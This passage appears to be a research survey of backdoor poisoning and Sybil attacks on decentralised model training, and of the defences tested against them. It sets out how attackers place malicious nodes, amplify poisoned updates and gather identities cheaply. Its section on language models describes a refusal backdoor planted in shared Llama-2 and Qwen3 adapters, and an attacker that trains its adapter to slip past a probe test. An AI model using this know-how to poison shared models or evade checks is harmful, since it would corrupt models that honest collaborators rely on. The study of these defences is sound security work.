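Extra links bring poison to a node sooner, but most also bring honest models. Syros and colleagues tested the second effect by removing links so that each node missed updates from zero, two, four or six of its neighbours. At 80% and 90% accuracy, missing updates generally helped the attacker. In the example with twelve neighbours, losing six honest updates would raise the amplified update's share from 45% to 63%. At 95% and 97% accuracy, missing updates no longer helped the attacker, because the backdoor was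 already working well.

Piaseczny and colleagues also found that, when data was uneven, the most effective attacker placement did less damage in denser networks of all three kinds. They suggest this is because honest nodes with more links have more chance to learn from each other. The trend was weaker with even data, where honest neighbours have less to learn from each other.

*CACTUS*, a backdoor attack with natural triggers, gives the opposite result for sparse networks. Feng and Stiller (2026) used triggers such as a cough in a speech recording or sunglasses on a face, and added them only to examples that already belonged to the target class, so every label stayed correct. The malicious nodes then measured how the trigger changed the model's internal representation of those examples. They applied the same change to the representations of other inputs and trained the model to give the target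 label for them.

With ten nodes, three of them malicious, average success on speech commands varied with the topology as follows:

| Topology | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 15.2% | 94.2% |
| Random, four links per node | 43.5% | 95.6% |
| Random, six links per node | 55.3% | 96.2% |
| Complete | 51.2% | 96.3% |

Feng and Stiller suggest that poison needs more steps to cross a sparse network, and that honest models dilute it in a complete network. The difference between the ring and the others is large enough to take seriously. The dip in the complete network is weak evidence for dilution, because each figure is an average over nine aggregation rules that behaved very differently. In the complete network, the attack succeeded between 85% and 96% of the time under five of the rules and less than 2% of the time under the other four. A change of 37 points under a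 single rule would produce the dip.

The protective rules didn't protect every task. Krum held the attack to 0.5% on speech but allowed 78.6% on a text classifier.

The number of malicious nodes affected attack success more than the topology did. In the complete network, where all positions are equal, average success on speech was 1.1% with one malicious node in ten, 51.2% with three, 81.6% with five and 98.8% with seven. An attacker who can create identities would therefore gain the most by going from one malicious node to three. Clean accuracy stayed at about 96% throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed the attack.

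Larger networks were safer in one experiment but not in another. With 30% of the nodes malicious, success fell to 33.7% with 20 nodes and 6.0% with 50. Feng and Stiller think that large models at different nodes may diverge as the network grows. It is also possible that each node had less data, so 20 rounds were no longer enough to complete the training. Clean accuracy was also lower, at 92.0%. Distance can't explain the fall, because every node in a complete network is a neighbour of every other. On a small model for detecting malware, the attack still reached 30% with 50 nodes, slightly more than with ten.

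Unfinished training may also explain why results on uneven data appear to conflict. Syros and colleagues found that uneven data helped their attack, while Feng and Stiller saw attack success drop to 11.3% at α = 0.1. Clean accuracy in Feng and Stiller's experiment was only 64.7%, so the nodes had not learned their ordinary task well either.

### How long a good position matters

The growth of the *CACTUS* backdoor shows why the length of training affects these comparisons. Under plain averaging, its success rate was 3.7% after five rounds, 31.4% after ten, 81.6% after fifteen and 95.4% after twenty. If a more distant node followed the same curve five rounds later, it would be at 3.7% after ten rounds, while the nearer node would be at 31.4%. After twenty rounds, the distant node would be at 81.6% and the nearer one at 95.4%, and the gap would eventually almost disappear.

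On this account, the gap closed for Syros and colleagues because they trained for up to 200 rounds with amplified updates, and it was wide for Gabrielli and Tolomei because they stopped after 30 rounds of a weaker attack. However, the gap does not always close. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024) ran their experiments for 1,000 cycles and still found a large effect of position.

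One study used a version of gossip learning in which a node sends messages to individual neighbours, and a message may contain only part of its model. The attackers put a nine-pixel trigger on 20% of their digit images and otherwise followed the protocol. In one comparison, 45 of 150 nodes were malicious, and the network had a Zipf degree distribution, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have hardly any. Making the best-connected nodes malicious instead of random ones raised backdoor success by 48 percentage points on average. It also lowered clean accuracy by 38 points, so the honest nodes could easily have noticed that something was wrong. On a small-world network, both effects were only a few points.

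A strong attack can saturate the whole network, after which position no longer matters. If the backdoor is weak and training by honest nodes keeps removing it, longer training only brings each node closer to the backdoor level that its position allows.

On the Zipf network, Pham and colleagues also found that 40 randomly placed attackers did only about 5% more harm than 20 at the best-connected nodes. An attacker who can easily create identities could thus make up for poor positions by roughly doubling the number of attacking nodes, at least if new nodes get the same kind of links as existing ones.

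### When nodes come and go

Pham and colleagues tested the effect of churn, the constant joining and leaving of nodes, by giving every node a 20% chance of being online in each round. Training took longer, but with randomly placed attackers the final results were close to those without churn, except when nodes sent their whole model in one message. In that case, the backdoor was less successful under churn than when every node was always online.

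Splitting the model into more pieces had a clearer effect. With eight or more pieces, random attackers achieved only 10% to 20% success on the four topologies without a Zipf distribution. Pham and colleagues suggest that this spreads the parameters that respond to the trigger across different messages, so honest nodes are less likely to receive them all.

In these experiments, malicious nodes were offline as often as honest ones, but an attacker who runs Sybils on a server has no reason to switch them off. If 45 Sybils were always online and 105 honest nodes were each online a fifth of the time, an average of 21 honest nodes would be online in any round. The Sybils would be 30% of the members but 68% of those online. Pham and colleagues leave permanently connected attackers to later work, so their results don't show that churn is harmless.

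Piaseczny and colleagues studied a simpler kind of change, in which some nodes and links failed after the attacker chose its positions. In geometric networks, the hybrid attack reduced accuracy to 21.9% when 10% of nodes and 2% of links failed, but only to 27.6% when 30% of nodes and 20% of links failed. In sparse networks grown like scale-free ones, attackers in random positions did the most damage in all but the mildest setting. These networks easily break into pieces, and an attacker at a carefully chosen node may then reach only its own piece.

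Deliberately changing the links between nodes could therefore make a captured position less valuable. But it would also give Sybils new neighbours to poison, so the network would have to control how nodes find each other.

### Robust aggregation against well-placed attackers

Researchers testing robust aggregation often give little thought to where the malicious nodes are. Gabrielli and Tolomei surveyed earlier experiments and found some with random positions and others with positions fixed by hand. One experiment made the last nodes in the numbering malicious. A defence can look good in such a test because the attackers are badly placed to do damage.

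To test how much the attackers' position matters, researchers repeated the evaluation of BALANCE, the defence proposed in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*. They kept the original networks of 20 nodes, four of them malicious, and changed only which nodes were malicious.

| Network | Original positions | Positions with the highest influence score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.2% backdoor success | 99.8% |
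| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

BALANCE accepts a neighbour's model if it is close enough to the node's own:

$$\lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert \le 1.5\, e^{-0.5\,t/T}\, \lVert \theta_i \rVert$$

With these settings, the limit falls from 1.5 times the length of the node's own parameter vector to 0.91 times by the final round *T*. This is so loose that, for the first four fifths of training, a node would accept even a model with every parameter set to zero. A backdoored model trained normally on partly poisoned data would pass easily.

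The accepted neighbours then supply three quarters of the new model. In some runs, the backdoor succeeded more with BALANCE than with plain averaging. Gabrielli and Tolomei suspect that the filter rejects some honest models and so gives more weight to the malicious ones that pass. An untargeted attack over 300 rounds did limited damage from the original placement but caused a steadily growing loss of accuracy from the better one.

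Keeping the network's structure secret is unlikely to solve the problem. *DBA-DFL* (2025) trains a neural network to estimate the distance between two malicious nodes from how backdoor success develops over time. Tests of a defence should therefore place attackers at random positions and at the worst positions the experimenters can find, and report the results for both.

### Trusting neighbours less than oneself

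Syros and colleagues tried three defences against six malicious nodes in their 60-node small-world network. The trimmed mean, set to drop one value at each end, slowed learning and still let the backdoor reach 100%. The six attackers were well connected, so many nodes probably had more than one malicious neighbour, and dropping one value at each end wasn't enough.

They then clipped every update, including the node's own, to a maximum length *C*. No single threshold gave both good protection and good accuracy. At *C* = 0.25, attack success fell to 40%, but accuracy also fell sharply. Larger thresholds offered little protection, and at 0.05 the models didn't learn at all.

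The proposed defence, two-norm clipping, uses a threshold of 0.1 for neighbours' updates and 1 for the node's own. After 200 rounds, attack success was zero and clean accuracy was 96%. The defence also stopped the attack on moderately uneven data (α = 1) with three malicious nodes, though accuracy rose more slowly.

On CIFAR-10, the nodes needed about 50 rounds to bring their models close enough together to learn from each other. Clipping would have hindered this, so Syros and colleagues began clipping only afterwards. Clipping then contained a backdoor attack in which one of the 30 nodes was malicious and didn't amplify its updates. Stricter clipping thresholds reduced accuracy more.

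Two-norm clipping is well suited to defending against a few attackers who exaggerate their updates. But like He and colleagues' clipping rule, it limits each neighbour's update separately, so ten Sybil neighbours pushing in the same direction can together match the longest update the node may use from its own training. Syros and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the clipping.

Biswas and colleagues object that there is no method for choosing the two thresholds, and that clipping limits a backdoor without identifying who sent it. Their own defence, ARGUS, makes use of the fact that all of an attacker's neighbours receive its model:

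1. A node looks for a small change to its images that makes the received model give the same answer to most of them. Such a pattern may be a trigger.
2. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found.
3. It rejects the model if enough of them report a similar pattern. A real trigger should look much the same to everyone, while false alarms differ because they depend on each node's own data.

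In experiments by Biswas and colleagues, ARGUS reduced backdoor success from over 70% to below 7%, and its clean accuracy was within five percentage points of that of a defence that knew the attackers in advance. But the number of confirmations it requires must be higher than the expected number of attackers, and every node needs at least one more honest neighbour than that number. An attacker who surrounds an honest node with Sybils could have them confirm a false alarm about it.

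### Where to put the defenders

If some positions are more valuable to an attacker, they should also be good places for a defence. Pan and Tang tested this in 20-node networks where only four nodes had the resources to inspect their neighbours' models. These nodes feed each model secret, random inputs. A clean model should not assign a high probability to any label for random noise, but a backdoored one may assign a high probability to the attacker's label. The inspecting nodes also check for unstable outputs and unusual internal activity, and they keep a trust score for each neighbour.

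The other nodes don't inspect anything. They put half of the weight on their own model, 45% on neighbours that inspect and 5% on the rest. The experimenters placed the four inspectors either at random or where they covered as many nodes as possible, with a preference for hubs and bottlenecks in the scale-free network. These are the results with 30% of nodes malicious:

| Task and topology | No defence | Inspectors at random | Inspectors placed by topology |
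|---|---|---|---|
| Text, scale-free | 59.4% | 28.8% | 9.9% |
| Text, equal degrees | 75.4% | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Traffic signs, scale-free | 59.9% | 12.7% | 4.1% |
| Traffic signs, equal degrees | 72.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Good placement helped most in networks with hubs to occupy. It helped less reliably in the regular networks, where randomly placed inspectors did slightly better on traffic signs when 10% or 20% of nodes were malicious. These differences were small compared with the variation between the three runs.

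Piaseczny and colleagues similarly propose concentrating monitoring where an attack would do the most damage. They also suggest bait nodes, which would look like attractive targets but exchange no models with the rest of the network. They haven't tested either idea.

Placing defenders is easier in a network with fixed, known membership than in an open one. Pan and Tang's ordinary nodes must know which neighbours are inspectors, and they let those neighbours determine almost half of their model. A Sybil that could pass as an inspector would therefore have more influence than an ordinary node, without having to capture a hub.

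## Making identities costly or verified

FoolsGold, SybilWall and the robust rules all evaluate participants by the models they send. Another approach is to limit how many identities one party can get, either by requiring the party to spend resources on each identity or by having someone check who is behind it.

### What a node can find out about strangers

In 2002, Douceur analysed what a node can establish about unknown identities when no trusted authority vouches for them. The node can test each identity itself or rely on identities it has already accepted.

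Two identities can prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone. A node might send each of them a puzzle with a short deadline. In Douceur's example, the node picks a random number *y*, and each identity must find numbers *x* and *z* such that a hash of all three ends in a given number of zero bits. The identity can find them only by trial and error, so each extra zero doubles the expected work, but the node can check an answer with a single calculation. A node could also test bandwidth, or test storage by asking each identity to keep a large random file.

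The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to solve, so an attacker with a hundred times that machine's computing power can pass as a hundred participants. The node must also test all identities at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another, each under a new name, and collect an unlimited number of identities.

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a framework for peer-to-peer training, weights votes on models by reputation. Its experiments compare this method with one that requires each new identity to use five seconds of processor time before it may vote. One processor core could register 17,280 identities a day this way, and all of them would keep their votes. The reputation method did better, but every newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5, so an attacker's total weight still grows with the number of its identities.

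Storage tests are a partial exception to the rule about timing, because a node can keep asking for excerpts from the file as long as an identity remains a member. But the file has to fill most of the disk for the test to work, which leaves honest participants little space for other work.

Vouching is even easier to exploit. If a node accepts any identity that *q* accepted identities vouch for, an attacker that gets *q* identities through the puzzles can introduce as many more as it likes. Even an attacker that can solve the puzzles for only one identity at a time benefits if honest nodes don't coordinate when they test identities. For example, if 99 honest nodes run their tests at different times and nine vouchers are enough, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of nine and end up with 11 identities that everyone accepts.

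Douceur concluded that a network without an authority would need participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests across the whole system, and a rule that each identity have more vouchers than there are faulty participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. Some systems rely on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, a network that treats each internet address as one participant depends on the organisations that allocate addresses, and a change in their policy can undermine its security.

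### Trust between people as the scarce resource

Internet addresses are also easy to collect. An attacker can steal unused ones or take over thousands of home computers, as Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2008) point out in *SybilGuard*. Their defence relies instead on a social network in which a link means that two people know each other and trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. The attacker can create a million identities, but it has to deceive a person for every link, or attack edge, between them and the honest participants. In a training network, an attack edge is a connection that carries models and does not represent personal trust.

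SybilGuard works as follows:

1. Each node randomly pairs every link by which a route can arrive with a link by which it leaves. The pairing stays fixed as long as the node's links don't change.
2. Each node starts a route along each of its links and lets it follow the pairings for *w* steps, about 2,000 in a network of a million nodes.
3. A node that wants to check a stranger, the verifier, accepts the stranger if enough of its own routes cross the stranger's.

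Routes from two honest nodes usually cross, because each passes through many random nodes. A Sybil's route must pass over an attack edge before it can cross an honest verifier's route, unless the verifier's own route reaches the Sybils. Since the pairings are fixed, all routes that pass over an attack edge in the same direction then follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. At most *w* different routes can therefore emerge from each attack edge, and SybilGuard accepts only one identity per route. With *g* attack edges, the verifier accepts at most *gw* Sybils, however many the attacker creates.

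In a simulated network of a million honest nodes, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 Sybils per attack edge (a link between a deceived person and a Sybil), so deceiving about 500 people was enough for the Sybils to outnumber the honest nodes. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced the number to about ten per attack edge, which raises the requirement to nearly 100,000 people. The paper also proves that no protocol of this type can reduce the number below some constant per attack edge, so the total always grows with the number of people the attacker deceives.

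SybilLimit's bound on Sybils per attack edge grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Scaling from a million nodes down to the 99 in Werthenbach and Pouwelse's network reduces the bound from ten Sybils per attack edge to about three. An attacker would then need to deceive about four people to introduce the thirteen Sybils that can reach every honest node in that network. This is a rough estimate, since SybilLimit's guarantee is for large networks.

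Both protocols assume that the honest part of the social network is fast mixing, which means that the position of a random walk soon depends very little on where it started. Mixing is slower when a community has few links to the rest of the network. The protocols detect Sybils by this same lack of links, so they can mistake honest people in such a community for Sybils. *SoK*, a survey of these defences by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, traces them to the theory of random walks and connects them with community detection, the search for tightly linked groups.

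Yu and colleagues tested the assumption on data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough to mix well, despite the communities in these networks. But a link on a social network is weaker evidence of trust than SybilGuard needs. Its design requires friends to exchange a secret key, for example by phone, and to limit themselves to perhaps 30 friends each. If people accept friend requests from strangers, attackers can easily create attack edges and the bound stops being useful.

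Some existing networks are built on personal vouching. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) examines Ğ1, a currency whose web of trust had 2,590 members in April 2020. Vouching would be harder for a training network that uses spare computers worldwide, because their owners may not know any existing members.

### SyDeLP: a puzzle for every model

SyDeLP, the 2025 protocol of Mosqueda González and colleagues, requires no acquaintances. It charges computing time for every model a node submits, so an identity keeps costing something after it has joined. Each round goes as follows:

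1. A training node downloads the shared model from a blockchain and trains it on its own data.
2. It signs the result and solves a puzzle that depends on its public key, the signed model and the latest block of the blockchain.
3. It sends the model and the solution to the verifiers, the nodes that maintain the blockchain. They discard late models and invalid solutions, and accept only one model per key.
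4. The verifiers apply a robust rule, such as Multi-Krum, and average the models it selects into the next shared model.
5. Each node whose model the rule selects gains a point, which makes its next puzzle easier. Each node whose model the rule rejects loses a point, down to a minimum of zero.

In SyDeLP, the verifiers build one global model, so there are no neighbourhoods or gossip averaging. SyDeLP's guarantee covers the malicious share of the whole network.

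SyDeLP's puzzle is a verifiable delay function, a calculation that extra processors can't speed up because each step needs the result of the one before. The answer comes with a short proof that it is right. Nobody can start early because the puzzle includes the latest block, and the deadline forces everyone to solve it in the same period. This comes close to the simultaneous tests that Douceur's argument requires, and SyDeLP repeats them every round.

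Douceur's other problem, unequal resources, remains. An attacker with 16 processor cores can't solve one puzzle faster, but it can solve 16 at once, while an honest owner of the same machine needs to solve only one. Honest nodes also have to finish training before they can start the puzzle, because the puzzle includes their signed model. A Sybil that submits random numbers can skip training and spend the whole round on puzzles.

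### How much easier the puzzle may become

Solving a full puzzle every round would be a burden on honest nodes, so SyDeLP rewards accepted models. If *D* is the initial difficulty and Φ is a node's number of points, its next puzzle has difficulty $D f(\Phi)$, rounded up, with

$$f(\Phi) = \left(\frac{T-\alpha}{T-1}\right)^{\Phi}$$

Here *T* is the planned number of rounds, and α (at least 1) controls how fast the puzzles get easier. With *T* = 100 and α = 2, each accepted model multiplies the difficulty by 98/99, so after 50 accepted models the puzzle is about 60% as difficult as it was at the start.

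An attacker can exploit rewards for good behaviour. Yu and colleagues had already objected to reputation systems because Sybils can behave well at first and attack later. Suppose an attacker can solve *P* full-difficulty puzzles per round, and the robust rule can withstand β malicious models. The attacker starts with *P* Sybils that send honest models. This earns them easier puzzles in the next round, so the attacker can use its spare computing power to add more Sybils. It repeats this until it has more than β Sybils, then switches to sending poisoned models.

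Mosqueda González and colleagues chose *f* to limit this growth. Write *s* for (α − 1)/(*T* − 1), so that $f(\Phi) = (1-s)^\Phi$. If the attacker uses all its power in one round, the same Sybils cost it $(1-s)P$ in the next, which leaves *sP* for newcomers. Over the whole run it can therefore gather

$$P + (T-1)\,sP = \alpha P$$

identities. The robust rule stays within its limit as long as αP ≤ β. With *T* = 100, α = 2 and *P* = 20, the attacker can add about one Sybil every five rounds and has 40 by the end.

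This calculation follows an attacker that keeps all its Sybils active, but letting some of them rest doesn't get around the limit. Earning Φ points costs at least

$$1 + (1-s) + \dots + (1-s)^{\Phi-1} = \frac{1 - f(\Phi)}{s}$$

full puzzles, and before the last round the attacker can solve at most $(T-1)P$ of them. Summed over all the Sybils it uses in the last round, $1 - f(\Phi)$ is therefore at most $s(T-1)P = (\alpha-1)P$. Their puzzles in that round cost $f(\Phi)$ each, and these costs add up to at most *P*. Adding the two sums gives the number of Sybils, which is again at most α*P*.

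Choosing α means balancing honest nodes' effort against security. The next table assumes that there are 100 rounds, that all of a node's models are accepted, and that a robust rule can withstand 40 malicious models.

| α | Difficulty after 50 rounds | Average difficulty over the run | Strongest attacker within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 40 puzzles per round |
| 2 | 60% | 63% | 20 puzzles per round |
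| 4 | 21% | 31% | 10 puzzles per round |

With α = 2, honest nodes save 37% of the puzzle work, but the network tolerates an attacker only half as strong. The saving depends on knowing the length of the run. If the same α applied to a run of 1,000 rounds, the difficulty after 50 accepted rounds would still be 95% of its starting value.

To use the proof, the network's designers need to know how much computing power an attacker might have, including what it could rent for a few hours. The proof also assumes that the robust rule always detects poison from up to β attackers and always accepts an attacker's honest models. When data is uneven across nodes, Multi-Krum may keep rejecting an honest specialist clinic's models, leaving it with full-difficulty puzzles, while Sybils that send typical models get easier ones as a reward.

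The puzzles limit the number of training nodes, but the verifiers, which must agree on each block, also need protection. *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* (2023) proves that if joining doesn't require a scarce resource, Sybils can satisfy any confirmation rule that only counts distinct identities. SyDeLP therefore needs a separate limit on who can become a verifier.

### The spam test

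Mosqueda González and colleagues tested SyDeLP on a small text classifier that detects SMS spam. The network had 100 training nodes, 33 of them malicious, and trained for 100 rounds. The malicious nodes flipped labels, reversed the signs of their updates or sent random numbers. Each attack had a uniform version, in which all Sybils sent the same parameters, and a diverse version, in which each produced its own.

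The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the model flags. SyDeLP stayed close to the attack-free score under more of the attacks than the two defences it was compared with, MAB-RFL and SybilWall. MAB-RFL did comparably well only against uniform attacks. SybilWall didn't effectively counter the poisoning, which is surprising for the uniform attacks, since it was built to detect Sybils that send the same model.

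No defence stopped diverse label flipping, which brought the F1 score almost to zero. Mosqueda González and colleagues suspect that similarity measures can't detect flipped labels when there are only two classes, or when the data is text. A model that labelled every message as harmless would also score zero, so the attackers may have stopped the model from detecting spam without making it label ordinary messages as spam.

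The experiment tests the robust rule more than the puzzles. It fixed the number of malicious nodes at 33 and set Multi-Krum to withstand 40, so the attack stayed within the limit that the puzzles are meant to enforce. Mosqueda González and colleagues left the blockchain and the worst-case attack, in which well-behaved Sybils gradually build up, for later work. SyDeLP's advantage over SybilWall in this test therefore comes from Multi-Krum. In an extended version of the paper, Mosqueda González and colleagues add a second dataset and a fourth type of attack, and again report that SyDeLP resisted poisoning better than existing defences.

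### Votes that anyone can check

If participants vote on each other's models, an attacker can also use several identities to vote down good models and damage their senders' reputations. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) addresses this by making voters publish the numbers behind each vote.

A node first publishes a hash of its update and the length of the change in each of the model's weight matrices. Only then does it reveal the update, to a committee of four to six nodes that a formula derives from the previous block. Each committee member makes two comparisons with the other updates it holds:

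- The update fails on size if, in at least two of the four weight matrices, the change is more than 2.5 times or less than 0.1 times the median.
- The update fails on direction if its cosine similarity to the median update is below −0.1.

Because the lengths and committee assignments are public, any node can recalculate the size comparison and expose a false vote. The direction comparison requires the updates themselves, so a node whose update fails can demand that the voter disclose them. The network permanently removes nodes that provably break a rule, for example by voting against their own published numbers. It only temporarily suspends nodes for unusual updates, since an honest node with uneven data can produce them too.

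Abed and colleagues trained a classifier for images of colon tissue on 20 nodes, and had three, six or nine of them vote against every update. The network removed all of these voters and no honest nodes, and accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.8%, compared with 77.6% without an attack. Nine of 20 is nearly half, so the check doesn't depend on a large honest majority. The attack was crude, however, because the votes contradicted the evidence that the attacking nodes published. A more careful colluder would invent a direction score to match its vote, and catching it would depend on someone challenging that score.

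Collusion was more damaging when six false voters joined four nodes that sent disguised poisoned updates. The network removed all six voters, but it missed the four poisoners and suspended four honest nodes. This left four poisoners among the ten remaining nodes, and accuracy fell to 67.7%. When attackers reversed the signs of their updates, the defence worked with eight attackers out of 20 nodes but failed with ten. Accuracy then fell to 13.2%, because the network judged updates against the attackers' shared direction and rejected 96% of the honest ones. None of the tests included a backdoor or flipped labels.

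PoCQ exposes dishonest voters, but it doesn't limit the number of identities. A node's public key is its identity, so if anyone can generate a key and join, a permanently removed voter can return under a new one. Newcomers also vote with a weight of 0.5, while the maximum is 1, so two new Sybils carry as much weight as one fully trusted node. The experiments used a fixed set of 20 nodes, so they didn't test PoCQ against an attacker who keeps adding identities.

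### What honest participants pay

Every way of limiting identities also burdens honest participants and keeps some of them out.

| Limit | What an attacker needs for more identities | What honest nodes pay | Who may be unable to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle in every round | More processors and electricity | Electricity and time in every round | Owners of slow or battery-powered devices |
| Deposit (stake) | More money to lock up | The use of their money, and the risk of losing it | People without savings |
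| Verified identity | False documents, borrowed credentials or a corrupt issuer | Paperwork, fees and privacy | People without documents, or whom the issuer refuses |
| Social links | More deceived people | The effort of vouching | Newcomers who know no member |

Puzzles and deposits favour rich attackers over poor honest participants. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, add that cost should be measured over time, as the cost of keeping the influence of *s* participants for *T* rounds. An attacker can reuse money and hardware, so this cost doesn't have to grow in proportion to *T*. If each identity requires a $1,000 deposit, ten identities tie up $10,000 whether they stay for one round or a thousand, and the attacker gets the money back at the end. With puzzles, the attacker can reuse its processors but has to pay for electricity each round.

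According to Maleki and colleagues' analysis, cost grows in proportion to both *s* and *T* only if each identity requires separate effort in every round, and nobody can transfer that effort or save it up. Live participation by a verified person would meet this condition, as long as people can't sell or share their credentials or have software take part for them. Checking a person once, at admission, isn't enough because it requires no effort in later rounds.

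A deposit also gives the network something to confiscate. *AetherWeave* (Alpturer, Doumanidis and Zohar, 2026) uses deposits to protect how nodes find each other. A node that asks for addresses chooses random numbers that determine which ones it receives, so an attacker can't fill the list with its own Sybils. A node that sends too many requests in one round reveals a secret that lets anyone destroy its deposit. Blockchain participants who already have a deposit pay nothing extra, and nodes without one can still join, with weaker guarantees. Cryptographic proofs hide which deposit belongs to which node, because otherwise anyone could link a network address to its owner's money.

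Confiscating deposits works well against excessive requests because they leave proof. Poisoning usually doesn't, since a poisoned model may look like one that an honest node trained on unusual data. Confiscating deposits on such uncertain evidence would punish some honest nodes, but waiting for proof would let most poisoners keep their money.

Verified identity takes little computing power and sets the strictest limit on fake identities, but it brings back a central authority. Yu and colleagues list the drawbacks: participants worldwide may not agree on whom to trust, the authority is a single point of failure, and demands for sensitive information or payment scare people away. *LiFeChain* (2025), a system for training across connected devices, issues certificates to its members and records every enrolment on a blockchain, so that members can notice if the issuer admits fake devices. It can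 also revoke the certificates of misbehaving nodes. Like the identity gate in the hospital experiments, this approach suits a group of known organisations better than a network that anyone may join.

### One identity can be enough

All these limits still allow an attacker at least one identity, because anyone can join who solves a single puzzle, posts a single deposit or obtains a single certificate. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, researchers propose resource tests to discourage attacks rather than prevent them, which is insufficient if an attack needs only a few identities. Two are enough to attack a user's anonymity in Tor, a network for private browsing.

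Peer-to-peer training has a similar problem, since a single attacker was enough for the backdoor in *Your Neighbors Know* to spread.

Limiting how many identities an attacker can have across the whole network doesn't protect every neighbourhood, because an attacker who can choose its neighbours can place its few identities around one node. Identity costs therefore work better combined with random neighbours, as in AetherWeave.

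Even then, the robust rule has to handle the attackers who remain. In the spam test, diverse label flipping succeeded with 33 malicious nodes, although Multi-Krum was set to withstand 40. Stricter puzzles could have reduced the number of attackers, but they couldn't have made the rule better at detecting flipped labels.

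## Language models and open training networks: experiments and records from operation

Even in a network that limits identities well, nodes still need a way to judge the models they receive. Most of the rules described so far compare parameters. With language models, a node can instead prompt a neighbour's model and examine the answers. CHORUS, the defence that Biswas and colleagues built for decentralised fine-tuning, works this way.

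### A backdoor among sixteen language models

Hospitals or law firms might want to adapt a language model together without pooling their documents. Retraining all its parameters would be expensive, so each node freezes the original model and trains an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. Where the original model has a weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted one uses

$$W_0 + s\,BA$$

where *A* and *B* are two much smaller matrices and *s* is a fixed scaling factor. Nodes train, exchange and average only *A* and *B*, which take up about 80 megabytes here.

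The network had 16 nodes with three neighbours each. The nodes fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B for 24 rounds on Alpaca and Dolly-15k, which are public collections of instructions and answers. Different kinds of task were concentrated at different nodes. One attacker planted the "BadMagic" refusal backdoor in 15% of its Alpaca examples or 30% of its Dolly examples. It discarded its neighbours' adapters so that they wouldn't dilute the backdoor.

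Without a defence, the backdoor worked 48% to 63% of the time at the attacker's neighbours, depending on the model and the data. For Llama-2 on Alpaca, nothing unusual happened for about ten rounds, but the backdoor's success rate at the worst-affected honest node then climbed to a final 78%, averaged over three runs. The runs differed a lot, and in one Qwen3 run an honest node ended up refusing every request containing the trigger.

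### How CHORUS tests an adapter

The **probe test** relies on language models' tendency to imitate examples in a prompt. A node shows the received adapter two ordinary instructions with their answers, and a third instruction that contains an odd word, such as "Placid", followed by a refusal. The node then makes a harmless request containing the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal far more often than a clean one, even though "Placid" is not the attacker's trigger. The node repeats this with 30 prompts and flags the adapter if it refuses more than a quarter of them.

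Using an unusual word makes little difference. When Biswas and colleagues used "the" instead, with evenly spread data, a backdoored adapter refused 60% of requests and a clean one refused 6.7%. With uneven data the margins were narrower, and one choice of word made clean adapters refuse 20% of requests, close to the limit.

One node's result can be wrong, so all the nodes that received the same adapter exchange their scores. Each node then rejects the adapter if more than half of the scores are above the limit.

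The **movability test** looks for the refusal that the adapter has memorised. The node replaces the refusal in the prompt with a helpful answer, collects phrases that keep recurring in the adapter's output, and pools them with the phrases other receivers found. For each phrase *y*, it measures how much more likely the phrase becomes when the prompt contains it as an example:

$$\Delta(\theta, y) = \text{mean over prompts of } \big[\ell_\theta(y \mid \text{with example}) - \ell_\theta(y \mid \text{without})\big]$$

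Here $\ell_\theta$ is the average log-probability that model θ assigns to each word fragment of *y*. A model that has memorised the phrase already considers it likely, so the example makes little difference. The node *i* compares the sender *j*'s adapter with its own and rejects it if

$$\frac{\Delta(\theta_j, y)}{\Delta(\theta_i, y)} < 0.1$$

For the attacker's refusal, Δ was about 1.07 for an honest node's own adapter and −0.08 for the attacker's, a ratio of −0.07. In runs with one to three attackers, the attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024 and honest ratios never fell below 0.110. The limit of 0.1 is just below the lowest honest ratio, so another model or task could well produce an honest ratio under the limit.

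Failing either test is enough to reject an adapter. The next table compares backdoor success at the attacker's neighbours with the success under an ideal defence that is given the attacker's identity.

| Model and data | No defence | CHORUS | Ideal defence | Honest adapters CHORUS rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 48.2% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
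| Qwen3, Alpaca | 62.6% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

CHORUS rejected the attacker's adapter at every neighbour in every round. Neither test did this alone. For Llama-2 on Alpaca, the probe test caught 90.3% of the poisoned adapters and the movability test caught 91.8%. The movability test misses poisoned adapters in the first rounds because it has not yet collected enough phrases. The probe test becomes less effective in later rounds. The attacker's average refusal rate fell from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24, presumably because an adapter that has fully memorised its trigger is less influenced by examples.

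An attacker who knew the probe words trained its adapter not to react to them. CHORUS still ejected the attacker in round 5. When the neighbours checked again in round 15, the adapter's refusal rates were all below 17%, low enough to pass the probe test, but the attacker was not readmitted because the adapter failed the movability test.

The defence makes training three to four times slower but adds almost nothing to network traffic. The main limitation is that Biswas and colleagues tested it only against backdoors that make a model reply with a fixed refusal. If a backdoor instead made a model write insecure code that differed each time, the movability test would have no recurring phrase to find.

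### Sybils that vote for each other

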